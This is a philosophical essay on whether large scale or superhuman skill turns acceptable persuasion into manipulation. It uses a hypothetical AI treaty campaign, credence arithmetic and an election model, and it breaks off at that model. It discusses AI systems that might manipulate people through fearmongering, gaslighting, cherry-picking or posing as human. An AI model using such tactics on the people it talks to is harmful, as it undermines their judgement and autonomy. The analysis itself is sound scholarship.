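# Whether scale and superhuman skill change the moral character of persuasion

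## The question, its terms and a test case

Persuasion means intentionally changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or threats. Lawyers, fundraisers, preachers and friends all practise it, and most people accept it when they frame a case favourably, tell a true story because it moves people, or pick the facts that favour one side. Philosophers have long asked where this becomes manipulation, which is influence that is at least presumptively wrong because of how it affects the hearer's decision-making.

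Much of that discussion concerns one person trying to influence another. Persuasion can go beyond that case in two ways. It can have a larger scale, which is the number of people that one persuader, or one system under one controller, addresses. It can also involve a wider skill gap, which is the difference between the persuader's ability to argue and influence and the audience's ability to assess and resist. The question is whether techniques that people accept from an ordinary human advocate become manipulative, or wrong in some other way, when the scale or the skill gap is very large.

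The worry predates AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) cites the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's complaint in 1958 that advertising was "the manipulation of consumer desire". Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and in 1997 Michael Phillips gathered evidence that the critics vastly overestimated its power. Both replies depend on facts about audiences as well as on a view of what manipulation is, and so does the dispute over AI persuaders.

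### Persuasion and rational persuasion

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state while that person keeps some freedom. This definition excludes failed attempts and chance remarks that change a mind, and McKenna uses the freedom condition to exclude manipulation as well. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion more broadly to include both rational persuasion and manipulation. The broader definition suits this report better because it leaves open whether a given piece of persuasion is manipulative.

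Rational persuasion works only by giving reasons that the hearer recognises as reasons and acts on. McKenna quotes a definition with four conditions: the speaker brings the hearer to adopt an attitude, the speaker does so only by giving reasons for it, the hearer adopts it because of those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. Suppose someone's argument for higher taxes prompts a listener to look into the matter, and she comes to agree because of something quite different that she reads afterwards. The speaker prompted her change of mind but did not rationally persuade her.

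McKenna uses a video of a factory farm with hardly any narration to illustrate that reasons need not be stated. The video seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming is wrong, and a viewer who changes her mind responds as rationally as someone who followed an explicit argument. Frames can work in a similar way. A conservative listener may refuse to consider the evidence on climate change until someone presents the problem as an opportunity for business innovation. On McKenna's view, the frame removes an obstacle to considering the evidence, and the evidence then persuades the listener. So strong feeling or a chosen frame does not by itself make persuasion non-rational.

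Selecting facts is harder to defend. McKenna also describes a historian who claims to present the facts "without spin" but offers only those that flatter a favourite figure, and calls this clearly manipulative. Part of the fault there, though, is the pretence of neutrality. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a cleaner case, in which the speaker sincerely and justifiably believes a thesis, knows of accurate information that the listener might take as evidence against it, and deliberately leaves that information out for fear that it would mislead. Many honest campaigners do this routinely.

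### What makes influence manipulative

No definition of manipulation is generally accepted. Most of the accounts Noggle surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fall into three rough groups, and the accounts differ on whether manipulation has to be hidden.

According to one family of accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. For example, a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level, and customers take more of it without noticing why. Defenders of such nudges point out that something has to go at eye level. Noggle answers that some jostling is inevitable on a crowded train too, but this does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival out of the door. Several philosophers in this family make hiddenness the defining feature. Alan Ware says the target must lack knowledge or understanding of how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum say she must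 be unaware of the influence and unable to become aware of it easily. Gregory Whitfield applies the requirement to the intention instead, which the manipulator must be able to deny. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are a problem for all these views because they happen in plain view. Other philosophers drop the secrecy requirement and say that the manipulator engages the target's deliberation and makes it worse, rather than bypassing it.

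Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception. A deceiver gets someone to adopt a false belief, while a manipulator may get her to adopt any faulty state of mind, such as attention fixed on something minor or an emotion out of proportion to its object. A mother who makes her grown son feel that spending one holiday elsewhere is desertion has tricked him into more guilt than the occasion deserves. He may know exactly what she wants, so these accounts do not require hidden influence, though a trick tends to work better on someone who fails to spot it. Defenders of these accounts disagree about how to judge whether a state of mind is faulty. Some use the persuader's own standards, so a campaigner who sincerely thinks a danger is grave does not manipulate people by frightening them about it. Others use the objective facts, in which case she may manipulate people without knowing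 it if she is wrong about the danger.

Pressure accounts of manipulation fit the teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in. The teenager hides nothing and causes no false belief, but makes refusing tiresome. This kind of pressure falls between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts the most. Hiding it would often defeat its purpose. Most philosophers who discuss such pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

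A newer proposal cuts across these families. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence towards a goal by means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. Suppose one campaign writes a speech to show people why they should agree, and another arrives at the same speech, word for word, by testing a thousand versions and keeping the one that persuaded the most people. On Klenk's view only the second campaign manipulates, which is a problem for any test that judges a message by its text alone.

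Writing on AI tends to put concealment near the centre of its definitions of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ties it to deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat covertness as common in manipulation but do not make it a necessary or sufficient condition. If manipulation must be hidden, a campaign that is open about its aims and methods does not become manipulative merely by reaching more people.

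Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. A common view is that there is a presumption against it, which can be cancelled or overridden. Context cancels it in football, where a feint wrongs nobody. A weightier reason overrides it when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Others dispute the strength of the presumption or its source. Shlomo Cohen counts a great deal of harmless social tact as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that manipulators who do wrong do so by infringing some other right.

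### The argument, once for scale and once for skill

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) takes up Luciano Floridi's word "hypersuasion", for influence that is overpowering and also cheap to deploy at scale. The word joins two ideas that need separate treatment, since a persuader might have either property without the other. For scale, the argument runs:

1. An ordinary advocate may use certain one-sided techniques on one listener without manipulating or otherwise wronging her.
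2. When one persuader uses the same techniques on a whole population, there are effects that no single conversation has. Small or improbable changes in individuals add up to a large outcome for the group (an aggregation effect), and one voice takes the place of many.
3. Effects of this kind can be enough to make the use of a technique manipulative, or wrong in some other way.
4. So techniques that are acceptable from an ordinary advocate can be manipulative or otherwise wrong when one persuader uses them on a whole population.

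For the skill gap, it runs:

1. An ordinary advocate may use certain one-sided techniques on one listener without manipulating or otherwise wronging her.
2. This is acceptable only because the listener can assess what she hears, refuse, and produce objections of her own, aloud or silently (psychologists call this counter-arguing).
3. A persuader who far outmatches her leaves her with too little of that ability.
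4. So techniques that are acceptable from an ordinary advocate can be manipulative or otherwise wrong when the persuader far outmatches the listener.

The scale argument depends on the idea that effects on a group can change the moral character of what a persuader does to each member. On the mechanism-only view, whether a technique is manipulative depends only on how it changes one hearer's mind, so effects on a group cannot change whether it is manipulative.

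The skill-gap argument draws on the standard assumption that permissible influence must be easy to resist. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* argues that this assumption has difficulty with paradigm cases of rational persuasion when "easy" means "without too much effort". A proof may be close to impossible to resist for someone who follows it, yet nobody thinks the mathematician has wronged her. A defender of the skill-gap argument has to explain how being unable to resist a campaigner is different.

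### Three claims that people run together

"Wrong at scale" can mean several things. The strongest reading is that scale turns the technique into manipulation. On this reading, a selection of facts that was fair advocacy across a kitchen table becomes manipulative when one system offers it to a nation. If so, each listener has grounds to complain about what the persuader did to her decision-making.

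A different claim is that the technique remains ordinary persuasion but becomes wrong to use for some other reason. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society draws on to discuss its affairs. That could happen even if every listener heard good reasons and weighed them well. The complaint would then be about power over public debate, and listeners who were never persuaded would have the same complaint.

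The most modest claim is that scale raises the stakes of a persuasive technique but leaves its moral character unchanged. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harms, which lie in how the persuasion works, from outcome harms, which follow from its success. In their example of an outcome harm, an AI system rationally persuades someone to eat more healthily, and that person then develops an eating disorder. If this happened to one in every 100,000 people persuaded, a person advising friends would probably never see a case, while a system that persuaded ten million people should expect about a hundred. The advice is the same in both cases, but the duty to check it is surely greater in the second.

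Support for one of these claims is easy to mistake for support for another. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) contrasts Peter, a psychopath who terrorises his companions in a remote village, with the same Peter once he has thousands of followers on social media. The contrast supports the claim about stakes, but Peter's conduct was already bad in the village, so the example cannot show that reach makes acceptable influence bad.

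The remedies differ too. If a technique has become manipulation, there is a presumption against using it. If the wrong is domination of public debate, the remedy might be to limit how much of the debate one actor controls, without restricting the technique. If only the stakes have grown, more care may be enough. Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation always consists in infringing some further right. Her view would blur the line between manipulation and other wrongs, but it would still matter which right was infringed.

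### A treaty campaign in four versions

To test the arguments, suppose a campaign wants governments to sign a treaty halting the most dangerous AI development. It uses one honest script and is open about its aim. The script contains accurate facts chosen to favour the treaty, and a true and frightening story. The speaker adjusts the conversation to the listener's concerns, so a parent hears more about children's futures and an engineer hears more about how inspectors would verify compliance.

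Each of the script's three parts is open to some suspicion. El-Sayed and colleagues rank groups of persuasive mechanisms by their risk of process harm, and the three parts resemble mechanisms at different levels. Personalisation ranks lowest. They regard fitting a sound argument to its hearer as compatible with rational persuasion, though it can make manipulative tactics more effective. Cherry-picking belongs to a group of intermediate risk. Fearmongering belongs to one of the two riskiest groups, but they define it as exaggerating or inventing dangers. Telling a true story need not meet that definition, but it does if the speaker presents an isolated incident as a trend.

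The campaign comes in four versions:

| | Ordinary skill | Far superior skill |
|---|---|---|
| One listener | Volunteer version: a volunteer talks to one person. | Virtuoso version: a persuader far better than any human talks to one person. |
| Ten million listeners | Mass version: one system, no better than the volunteer, talks to ten million people. | Combined version: one system, far better than any human, talks to ten million people. |

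The mass version consists of separate conversations under one controller, because a broadcast could not adjust to each listener. In the virtuoso version, the persuader chooses more shrewdly among true facts, times its points better and answers objections better, but still may not lie or threaten. A large skill gap is plausible, because in the June 2026 experiments quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

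The volunteer version is the baseline. If the volunteer believes that the fear fits the danger and does not badger anyone, this version would probably be acceptable to most people and under most accounts of manipulation. A strict reader of Ware might still object, because a listener who does not know which facts the volunteer left out lacks some understanding of how the influence works. For that reader, the technique is already manipulative in the volunteer version, so the mass and virtuoso versions cannot make it manipulative.

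### What philosophy can test and what needs data

Whether the volunteer acts acceptably is a philosophical question, and philosophers can test an answer by checking whether it is consistent with verdicts on similar cases. The same is true of the claims that effects on a group can make a technique manipulative or otherwise wrong, and that one-sided persuasion is acceptable only because the listener can resist. Gabriel and colleagues give both claims some support, because they judge influence by the distribution of benefits and harms and the relationship between the parties, as well as by the psychological mechanism. For example, advertising that people accept from a company may not be acceptable from an AI companion. Any of these factors might make a moral difference between the versions, but each still needs an argument to show that it does.

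The remaining premises are empirical, so conceptual analysis alone cannot establish them. Whether ten million conversations shift a population depends on the size of the average effect, how long it lasts, and whether rival campaigns cancel it. Whether one persuader crowds out others depends on whom people listen to. Whether a far superior persuader leaves listeners too little ability to resist depends partly on how well they counter-argue, which researchers can measure, and partly on how much resistance is enough, which researchers cannot determine from the data. Many experiments report attitude change in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a sound argument can produce the same number as a successful trick.

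## The argument that only the mechanism matters

If the mechanism-only view is right, reaching more listeners cannot make persuasion manipulative, and a speaker's skill can do so only by changing how each listener makes up her mind. The mass and virtuoso versions of the treaty campaign would then not be manipulative, as long as each listener forms her opinion the way the volunteer's listener does.

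### The case for the view

The idea of judging influence by its means is old. John Stuart Mill ruled out compulsion and control as ways of moving other people, but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. Cholbi (2016) observes that such remarks suggest the problem with paternalism is its use of non-rational means. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a similar rule from bioethics, where the standard analysis has treated rational persuasion as always permissible because it respects people as agents. There is no reference to the size of the audience in either Mill's distinction or the bioethics rule.

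Suppose a woman talks to the treaty campaign's system for ten minutes and comes away in favour of the treaty. The next day she learns that ten million other people had similar conversations with it. The controller's power may alarm her, but she has learned nothing new about how she reached her own opinion. The facts she heard are still true, and she had the same chance to object to them. If she had no complaint about her treatment before, it is hard to see how the system's conversations with other people could give her one.

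Repetition multiplies the wrong of a lie, but it does not seem to make an acceptable conversation wrong, even over ten million conversations. A teenager who asks a parent for a phone may not be manipulating her the first time but may be by the hundredth. A defender of the view has a good explanation for this, which is that the hundredth request works by wearing the parent down, so repetition has changed the mechanism. That change does not occur when a campaign approaches ten million different people once each.

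Being good at giving reasons is not a vice. A doctor who explains a treatment clearly leaves the patient better able to decide than one who explains it badly. If one person may give a listener certain reasons, it would be odd to forbid someone else from giving the same reasons well.

The defender can still agree that a campaign with ten million listeners should check its facts more carefully, and that one controller should not dominate public debate. She denies only that these concerns about scale make the conversations manipulative. Some people go further and hold that persuasion wrongs nobody if its mechanism is unobjectionable. That claim is much stronger and much easier to refute.

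### Sorting AI persuasion by mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, apply this approach to AI outputs. They call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to damage the person's decision-making. Neither definition refers to how many people receive the output.

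By these definitions, manipulation always involves a process harm and rational persuasion never does, though either can lead to an outcome harm. The team ranks mechanisms in six groups by their risk of process harm.

| Group of mechanisms | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, fearmongering | Higher |
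| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to her views | Lower |

Gaslighting, which means destabilising someone's sense of reality, ranks high among harmful mechanisms because it reduces that person's autonomy whatever the persuader's aim. Outcomes depend far more on circumstances, since encouragement to count calories may help one user but harm another who is already underweight. Focusing on mechanisms therefore suits developers, who can train a model not to gaslight anyone without predicting what each user will do next.

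This is a working method more than a defence of the mechanism-only view. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process largely for practical reasons: people agree more about which processes are harmful, developers can act on them sooner, and companies have neglected them. They also think precaution is necessary partly because no human reviews the vast number of conversations between users and AI systems, so scale matters to them as a reason for care. But the existence of millions of similar conversations does not move any one of them up the ranking, and a defender of the mechanism-only view would agree that it shouldn't.

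### How finely to describe a mechanism

Whether two persuaders use the same mechanism depends on how one describes it. Suppose the virtuoso persuader offers forty accurate facts in ten minutes, and the listener has time to think about four of them. If the mechanism is "giving reasons", the volunteer uses it too. If it is "giving reasons faster than the listener can check them", the volunteer does not, and the virtuoso's greater skill has produced a new technique. If the choice between these descriptions is only a matter of taste, the mechanism-only view cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which description one chooses.

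Very coarse descriptions of the mechanism fail. "Giving reasons" would cover a sound argument in a language the listener does not speak. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude this case from rational persuasion, along with arguments in technical jargon the listener cannot follow, because they think such arguments veer towards manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. So the same words can be rational persuasion for one listener but not for another, depending partly on their abilities. Very fine descriptions fail too. If the mass campaign's mechanism is described as "giving reasons to one listener among ten million", scale becomes part of the mechanism, and the mechanism-only view is compatible with any verdict about scale.

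The defender's best reply is that the definition of a mechanism already fixes the level of detail. A mechanism is the process by which a message changes one hearer's mind, so a finer description is relevant only if it marks a difference in that process. A listener who considers four facts and finds them convincing is responding to the facts, while one who hears thirty-six more without considering them and concludes that there must be a strong case is responding to their number or to the speaker's fluency. An experimenter could try to tell these two processes apart, for example by replacing most of the forty facts with weak ones and seeing whether the listener's opinion moves just as far.

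Under this test, skill and scale matter in different ways in the treaty campaign. A superior persuader may change the mechanism by arguing in ways the listener can't keep up with. It may also leave the mechanism alone by picking the four most relevant facts and explaining them well, so that she reasons as she would have anyway, but with better material. The verdict on the virtuoso version therefore depends on how the persuader uses its skill. Scale changes the mechanism only if being one of ten million listeners affects how she forms her opinion. That could happen if her neighbours repeat what the same system told them and she mistakes this for independent agreement.

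Some cases are hard to classify by mechanism. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes a speaker who offers reasons and expects the listener to appreciate them, but leaves her no room to argue back. Galley calls the result "subtle deference" and holds that the listener still exercises her rational autonomy, and that the speaker's fault is an authoritative air and a failure to return respect. One could equally think that reasons work differently on someone who is not free to question them. Philosophers have also reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who holds that only the mechanism matters may therefore be unable to tell whether a particular case is manipulation, even when she knows which mechanism is involved.

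### Good reasons that still wrong the listener

A persuader who does nothing but give reasons may still be acting wrongly. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue for this in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, using the same four conditions as the definition that McKenna quotes. In short, the speaker gives nothing but reasons, the hearer changes her mind because of them, and the speaker intends this. Mitchell and Douglas need the conditions only to be jointly sufficient, because they want cases that nobody would deny are rational persuasion. A reason must be a fact that counts in favour of the attitude the speaker wants the hearer to adopt, and the speaker must state it explicitly, so lies, threats, bribes and subliminal images do not qualify. A speaker who sets out to persuade a group also intends to persuade each member of it, so the mass campaign could meet the conditions for each of ten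 million hearers.

They then list five features that plausibly make influence wrong. It may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way. They assume each is a fault and look for cases of rational persuasion that have at least one.

In their simplest example, Daphne knows that the shop round the corner is unexpectedly closed and wants Charles to believe it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in its window says so, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to mentioned a closure. Everything she says is true, but Charles reasons sensibly from it to a false conclusion.

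If Daphne had not walked past the shop and had given the same reasons sincerely, exactly the same thing would have happened in Charles's mind, but she would not have deceived him. This is awkward for the mechanism-only view even as a claim about manipulation, because many people would call the original Daphne manipulative and nobody would say so of the sincere one. What the speaker knows seems to matter, as well as what happens in the hearer's mind. The treaty volunteer falls somewhere between the two Daphnes, because she believes her conclusion but leaves out facts that she knows count against it.

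Mitchell and Douglas also discuss Claudia Mills's example of a politician. He talks about jobs in a conservative neighbourhood hit by recession, mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, and mentions his planned cuts to AIDS research only at a rally against the deficit. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas object that he chooses his topics by what will win votes, so each audience may wrongly conclude that he has nothing important to say about the rest. In a separate article on targeted audiences, Mitchell argues that communicators who select which arguments each audience sees are liable to mislead people, even if every argument is sound. Whether this objection applies to the treaty campaign depends largely on why the campaign adjusts its script. An engineer who hears mostly about inspections may be hearing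 what matters most to her. If the campaign steers her away from the weak points in its inspection plan because she would notice them, the objection applies to the volunteer as much as to the machine.

Other wrongs concern the persuader's place in the listener's life. As Galley presents it, George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) centres on a father and daughter. Claire has offers from law schools and philosophy doctoral programmes, and a month to choose. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will weigh everything properly. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials to get her to choose law, and he is not open to persuasion in return. Tsai holds that rational persuasion is paternalistic when it meets three conditions: the persuader acts from distrust of the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, he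 conveys that distrust, and he intrudes on her deliberation so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently. Peter meets all three, although his information may be perfectly accurate.

Galley replies that the example relies on features "extraneous to the method of rational persuasion". Had Peter mentioned one article that Claire might have missed, spoken tentatively and listened to her answer, he would still have been acting on some distrust, but hardly in an insulting way. Galley adds that refusing to reason with people because one doubts their competence can also be paternalistic, as when a professor decides that a waitress who rejects vaccines is a lost cause and keeps his evidence to himself. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be objectionable but traces the wrong to acting against the agent's will.

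Whoever is right about Peter, his attitude and timing are at least part of the trouble, and neither is a fact about how good reasons work on a mind. The bold claim that an innocent mechanism guarantees a permissible act is therefore false, even when a persuader of ordinary skill addresses only one person. Peter's case is less of a problem than Daphne's for the narrower claim about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she does not want them. He is trying to influence her too much, but he does not seem to be manipulating her. Standing is also less of a worry when the subject is a treaty than when it is a career or a pregnancy, since strangers often canvass one another about public questions.

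Mitchell and Douglas do think that scale matters. They name five features of online settings (the amount of content, the number of people within reach, speed, precise targeting, and users' lack of inhibition) that make wrongful rational persuasion more frequent, more serious or more widespread. A climate sceptic, for instance, can quickly collect enough weak evidence online to impress a layperson. As support, they cite a 2017 experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, in which participants saw a petition against the idea of human-caused climate change, signed by 31,000 supposed scientists, alongside the information that 97% of climate experts accept it. The two cancelled out, and average estimates of the scientific consensus did not change significantly. The petition is a doubtful example of rational persuasion by Mitchell and Douglas's own standard, since they require reasons to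 be facts. More important for the mechanism-only view, a single speaker could do each wrong they describe to a single hearer. They argue that the internet spreads and worsens such wrongs, not that it creates one where every individual act was innocent.

### Judging a message by where it leaves people

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares what a message leads people to think with what they would think under "semi-ideal conditions", regardless of how the message works. Under these conditions, people have seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question and have had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Tarsney does not assume that they reason well, because someone else would then have to judge what good reasoning is.

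A statement is then deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition depends on the speaker's intentions, which makes them easier to apply to AI systems, because philosophers disagree about whether such systems have intentions.

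Credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, make the definition more exact. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 0.5 that the treaty would work, and the campaign's message raises it to 0.8. With all the available information and enough time, she would settle on 0.6, her reflective credence. The message has moved her in the right direction but too far, since she was 0.1 away from her reflective credence before it and is 0.2 away afterwards. If the message tends to have this effect on her, it is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, even if every word is true.

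A message misleads a listener when |*m* − *r*| > |*p* − *r*|, where *p* is her credence before the message, *m* her credence after it and *r* her reflective credence. The listener in this example is misled if her credence ends up below 0.5 or above 0.7. For more complicated questions, Tarsney also suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Here the divergence, measured from her reflective credence with natural logarithms, rises from about 0.02 to about 0.10, so the message misleads her by this measure too.

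The same message can affect a more sceptical listener without misleading her. She might start at 0.3 and also end at 0.8, with the same reflective credence of 0.6. The message has not misled her, because she ends 0.2 from her reflective credence, having started 0.3 from it. A one-sided script may bring people who knew little of the case for the treaty closer to their considered view, and push people who were already nearly there well past it.

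Skill can also change the verdict. Suppose that the volunteer would have moved the first listener from 0.5 to 0.65, which is closer to 0.6, while the virtuoso persuader moves her to 0.8. Only the virtuoso misleads her, although both stuck to true facts. Scale has no such effect. If ten million people each move from 0.5 to 0.65 and each would settle on 0.6, the message has misled none of them. So even Tarsney's definition, which does not depend on mechanisms at all, does not directly support the idea that scale turns acceptable persuasion into manipulation. Tarsney does mention the sheer quantity of AI content, and the loss of the rough parity that limits how far humans can exploit one another, but as reasons for holding AI to stricter standards.

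The defender can say that this is a proposal for regulating AI more than an account of what manipulation is. Tarsney openly extends the words "deceptive" and "manipulative" to behaviour that people would not ordinarily describe that way in a human. A sincere volunteer would count as deceptive if her enthusiasm happened to raise her listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.8, and it is strange to call an honest mistake deceptive.

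A more serious problem is that a bad process can lead people to a good choice. Suppose a campaigner gets someone to donate by making her feel absurdly guilty, and she would have endorsed the donation on reflection. The guilt trip was not manipulative by Tarsney's definition, because it did not move her away from the choice she would endorse, yet she could reasonably resent it. Tarsney would reply that suspicious processes are often harmless. People might act on a system's advice without deliberating because the system is trustworthy. That is a good reason not to treat every shortcut as manipulation, but it does not excuse the guilt trip.

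Reflective credence is also very hard to measure. Tarsney suggests comparing people's beliefs before a message, after it, and in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can arrange, but estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work. A campaigner in the middle of a conversation doesn't know the listener's reflective credence.

These replies show that outcomes cannot simply replace mechanisms, but they do not make the overshoot unimportant. A listener who takes a selected set of facts for a fair sample can overshoot without making any mistake in her reasoning. Charles weighed his reasons properly and still went wrong, because Daphne had chosen them. A defender therefore cannot explain the overshoot away by saying that anyone who weighed the reasons properly would have ended at 0.6, and that a listener at 0.8 must have fallen for a trick.

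### What remains of the view

To deal with the Daphne case, the defender has to take into account what the speaker knows and why she chose this message, as well as what happens in the hearer's mind. The view is then no longer strictly mechanism-only, but it still holds that whatever makes persuasion manipulative lies within the encounter between one speaker and one hearer, which is the claim that matters for scale. Mitchell and Douglas, Tsai and Tarsney give no reason to abandon that claim, since they could reach all their verdicts about a speaker with an audience of one.

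The skill-gap argument is compatible with this amended view. Its supporters need to show that a far superior persuader changes what happens in the encounter, for instance by leaving the listener unable to check what she hears or to notice what is missing. The scale argument is harder to reconcile with the amended view. Scale can help to bring about manipulation, since only a campaign with many listeners can test a thousand versions of a speech and keep the most persuasive. On Klenk's definition, that speech would manipulate even a person who heard it alone. But the manipulation would lie in how the campaign chose the speech, and a large campaign that chose its words to show people reasons would not count as manipulative.

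Even if no listener has a complaint about her own conversation, someone could still have a complaint about the campaign holding all ten million, because its effect on the whole population is not something it did to any one listener. The argument from repetition shows only that holding more conversations doesn't create a complaint about any one of them.

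## The argument from many small effects

In their 2022 critique of "automated influence", the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that anyone who examines one encounter at a time will miss most of what is wrong with it. They use the term to mean using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target those people with messages, products or content meant to shape their behaviour. They are mainly concerned with advertising, search results, recommendations and newsfeeds. An honest campaign that talks to people about a treaty is rather different, so it isn't obvious how much of their argument applies to it.

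### Wrongs to individuals and changes to society

Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a social practice. One is interactional criticism, in which the critic considers whether particular agents, in their dealings with each other, harm someone who has a claim against such treatment. The claim must be "self-authenticating", meaning it is enough by itself to give other people a duty. A slave has such a claim to freedom, and it gets no weaker if abolitionists fail to win support.

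Structural criticism concerns the cumulative effects of many interactions, both on who ends up with power, knowledge and resources and in ways that are large for a society but small for each member. Benn and Lazar do not think anyone has a self-authenticating claim to a particular distribution of power. A society has to decide together which distribution it wants, so critics of the present one have to persuade their fellow citizens.

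They illustrate the difference with personal data. One person's browsing history is worth almost nothing, so a company that takes it in return for a free service hardly exploits her. But all the users together give up something very valuable, along with control over what companies learn from it.

In the same way, Benn and Lazar could accept that no listener has a complaint about her own conversation and still object to the treaty campaign as a whole.

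### How stochastic manipulation works

Their account begins with individuals. They hold that one person manipulates another if he undermines her decision-making power in order to change her behaviour, for example by preying on a passing whim or a cognitive bias. Decision-making power is roughly the ability to choose among one's options, given one's beliefs, in ways that advance one's goals. The manipulator may do this openly. He wrongs her by subordinating her will to his and by placing himself above her, which is disrespectful.

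Benn and Lazar think manipulation is more serious when it is more successful and when it leaves the victim with a much worse option than she would otherwise have chosen. Online advertising is usually not very serious by either standard. The research they cite suggests that an advert seldom changes what a given person does, and buying one brand rather than another usually matters little. Even a voter who switches sides loses almost nothing personally, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the result. They make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world changes because of what a platform shows them.

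An intervention that has a low chance of changing any one person's behaviour can still have a substantial effect on the behaviour of a group. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, and add that it exploits weaknesses in how groups make decisions, especially their members' failure to coordinate. For example, Amazon's Prime badge may steer each shopper to a product that suits her. Even if no shopper makes a mistake, their combined purchases can put Amazon's competitors out of business.

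Benn and Lazar deny that stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the individuals it sways. Suppose Anna manipulates Ben by a method that nearly always works. She then tries a rarely successful method on twenty-five other people, and it works only on Carl. Benn and Lazar assume that when an attempt is unlikely to succeed, failure makes it not very much less wrong. If Anna wronged Carl as badly as Ben, she would therefore have wronged each of the other twenty-four almost as badly. That is implausible, so they conclude that she wronged Carl less than Ben. They explain the difference by arguing that manipulating someone shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to succeed than when it is almost certain to. Lazar (2017) defends a related idea in *Risky Killing*, that killing an innocent person more riskily shows greater disrespect for him.

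The assumption about failed attempts is open to doubt. Benn and Lazar concede that Carl's autonomy suffers as much as Ben's. It is not absurd for someone who thinks this loss is the main thing wrong with manipulation to say that Carl has a serious complaint and the other twenty-four have a slight one. On that view, a manipulator who switches 50,000 votes through attempts that were each unlikely to succeed has seriously wronged 50,000 people. But Anna was manipulating people from the start, so the example concerns how bad manipulation is when it is unlikely to succeed. It cannot show that an honest conversation becomes manipulation when someone holds enough of them.

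Benn and Lazar worry most about the power a few people have to influence so many, and less about which outcome a society ends up with. They also worry about distrust. If some citizens might be Cylons, the humanoid robots of science fiction that a central controller can reprogramme, the others could no longer deliberate with them in good faith. The mere suspicion would do damage even if there were hardly any Cylons. Finally, they think the worst manipulation online is of an older kind. Recommendation algorithms lead people to human manipulators, who lie to them and play on their fears. Those victims do have weighty complaints of their own.

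### An election that turns on one voter in a hundred

Suppose ten million people vote on the treaty and its opponents lead by 50.5% to 49.5%, or 100,000 votes. Each opponent who switches sides cuts the lead by two votes, so 50,000 switches produce a tie. That is 1 in 200 of all voters, but only the treaty's 5,050,000 opponents can switch in its favour, and 50,000 is 1 in 101 of them. A message with a 1 in 200 chance of switching each opponent would win over about 25,000 and only halve the lead.

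A small change in the rate changes the result a lot. The chances below assume that the campaign talks to every opponent and that each one switches independently of the others.

| Chance of switching each opponent | Expected switches | Chance that the treaty wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 102 | 49,510 | about 1% |
| 1 in 101 | 50,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50,500 | about 99% |

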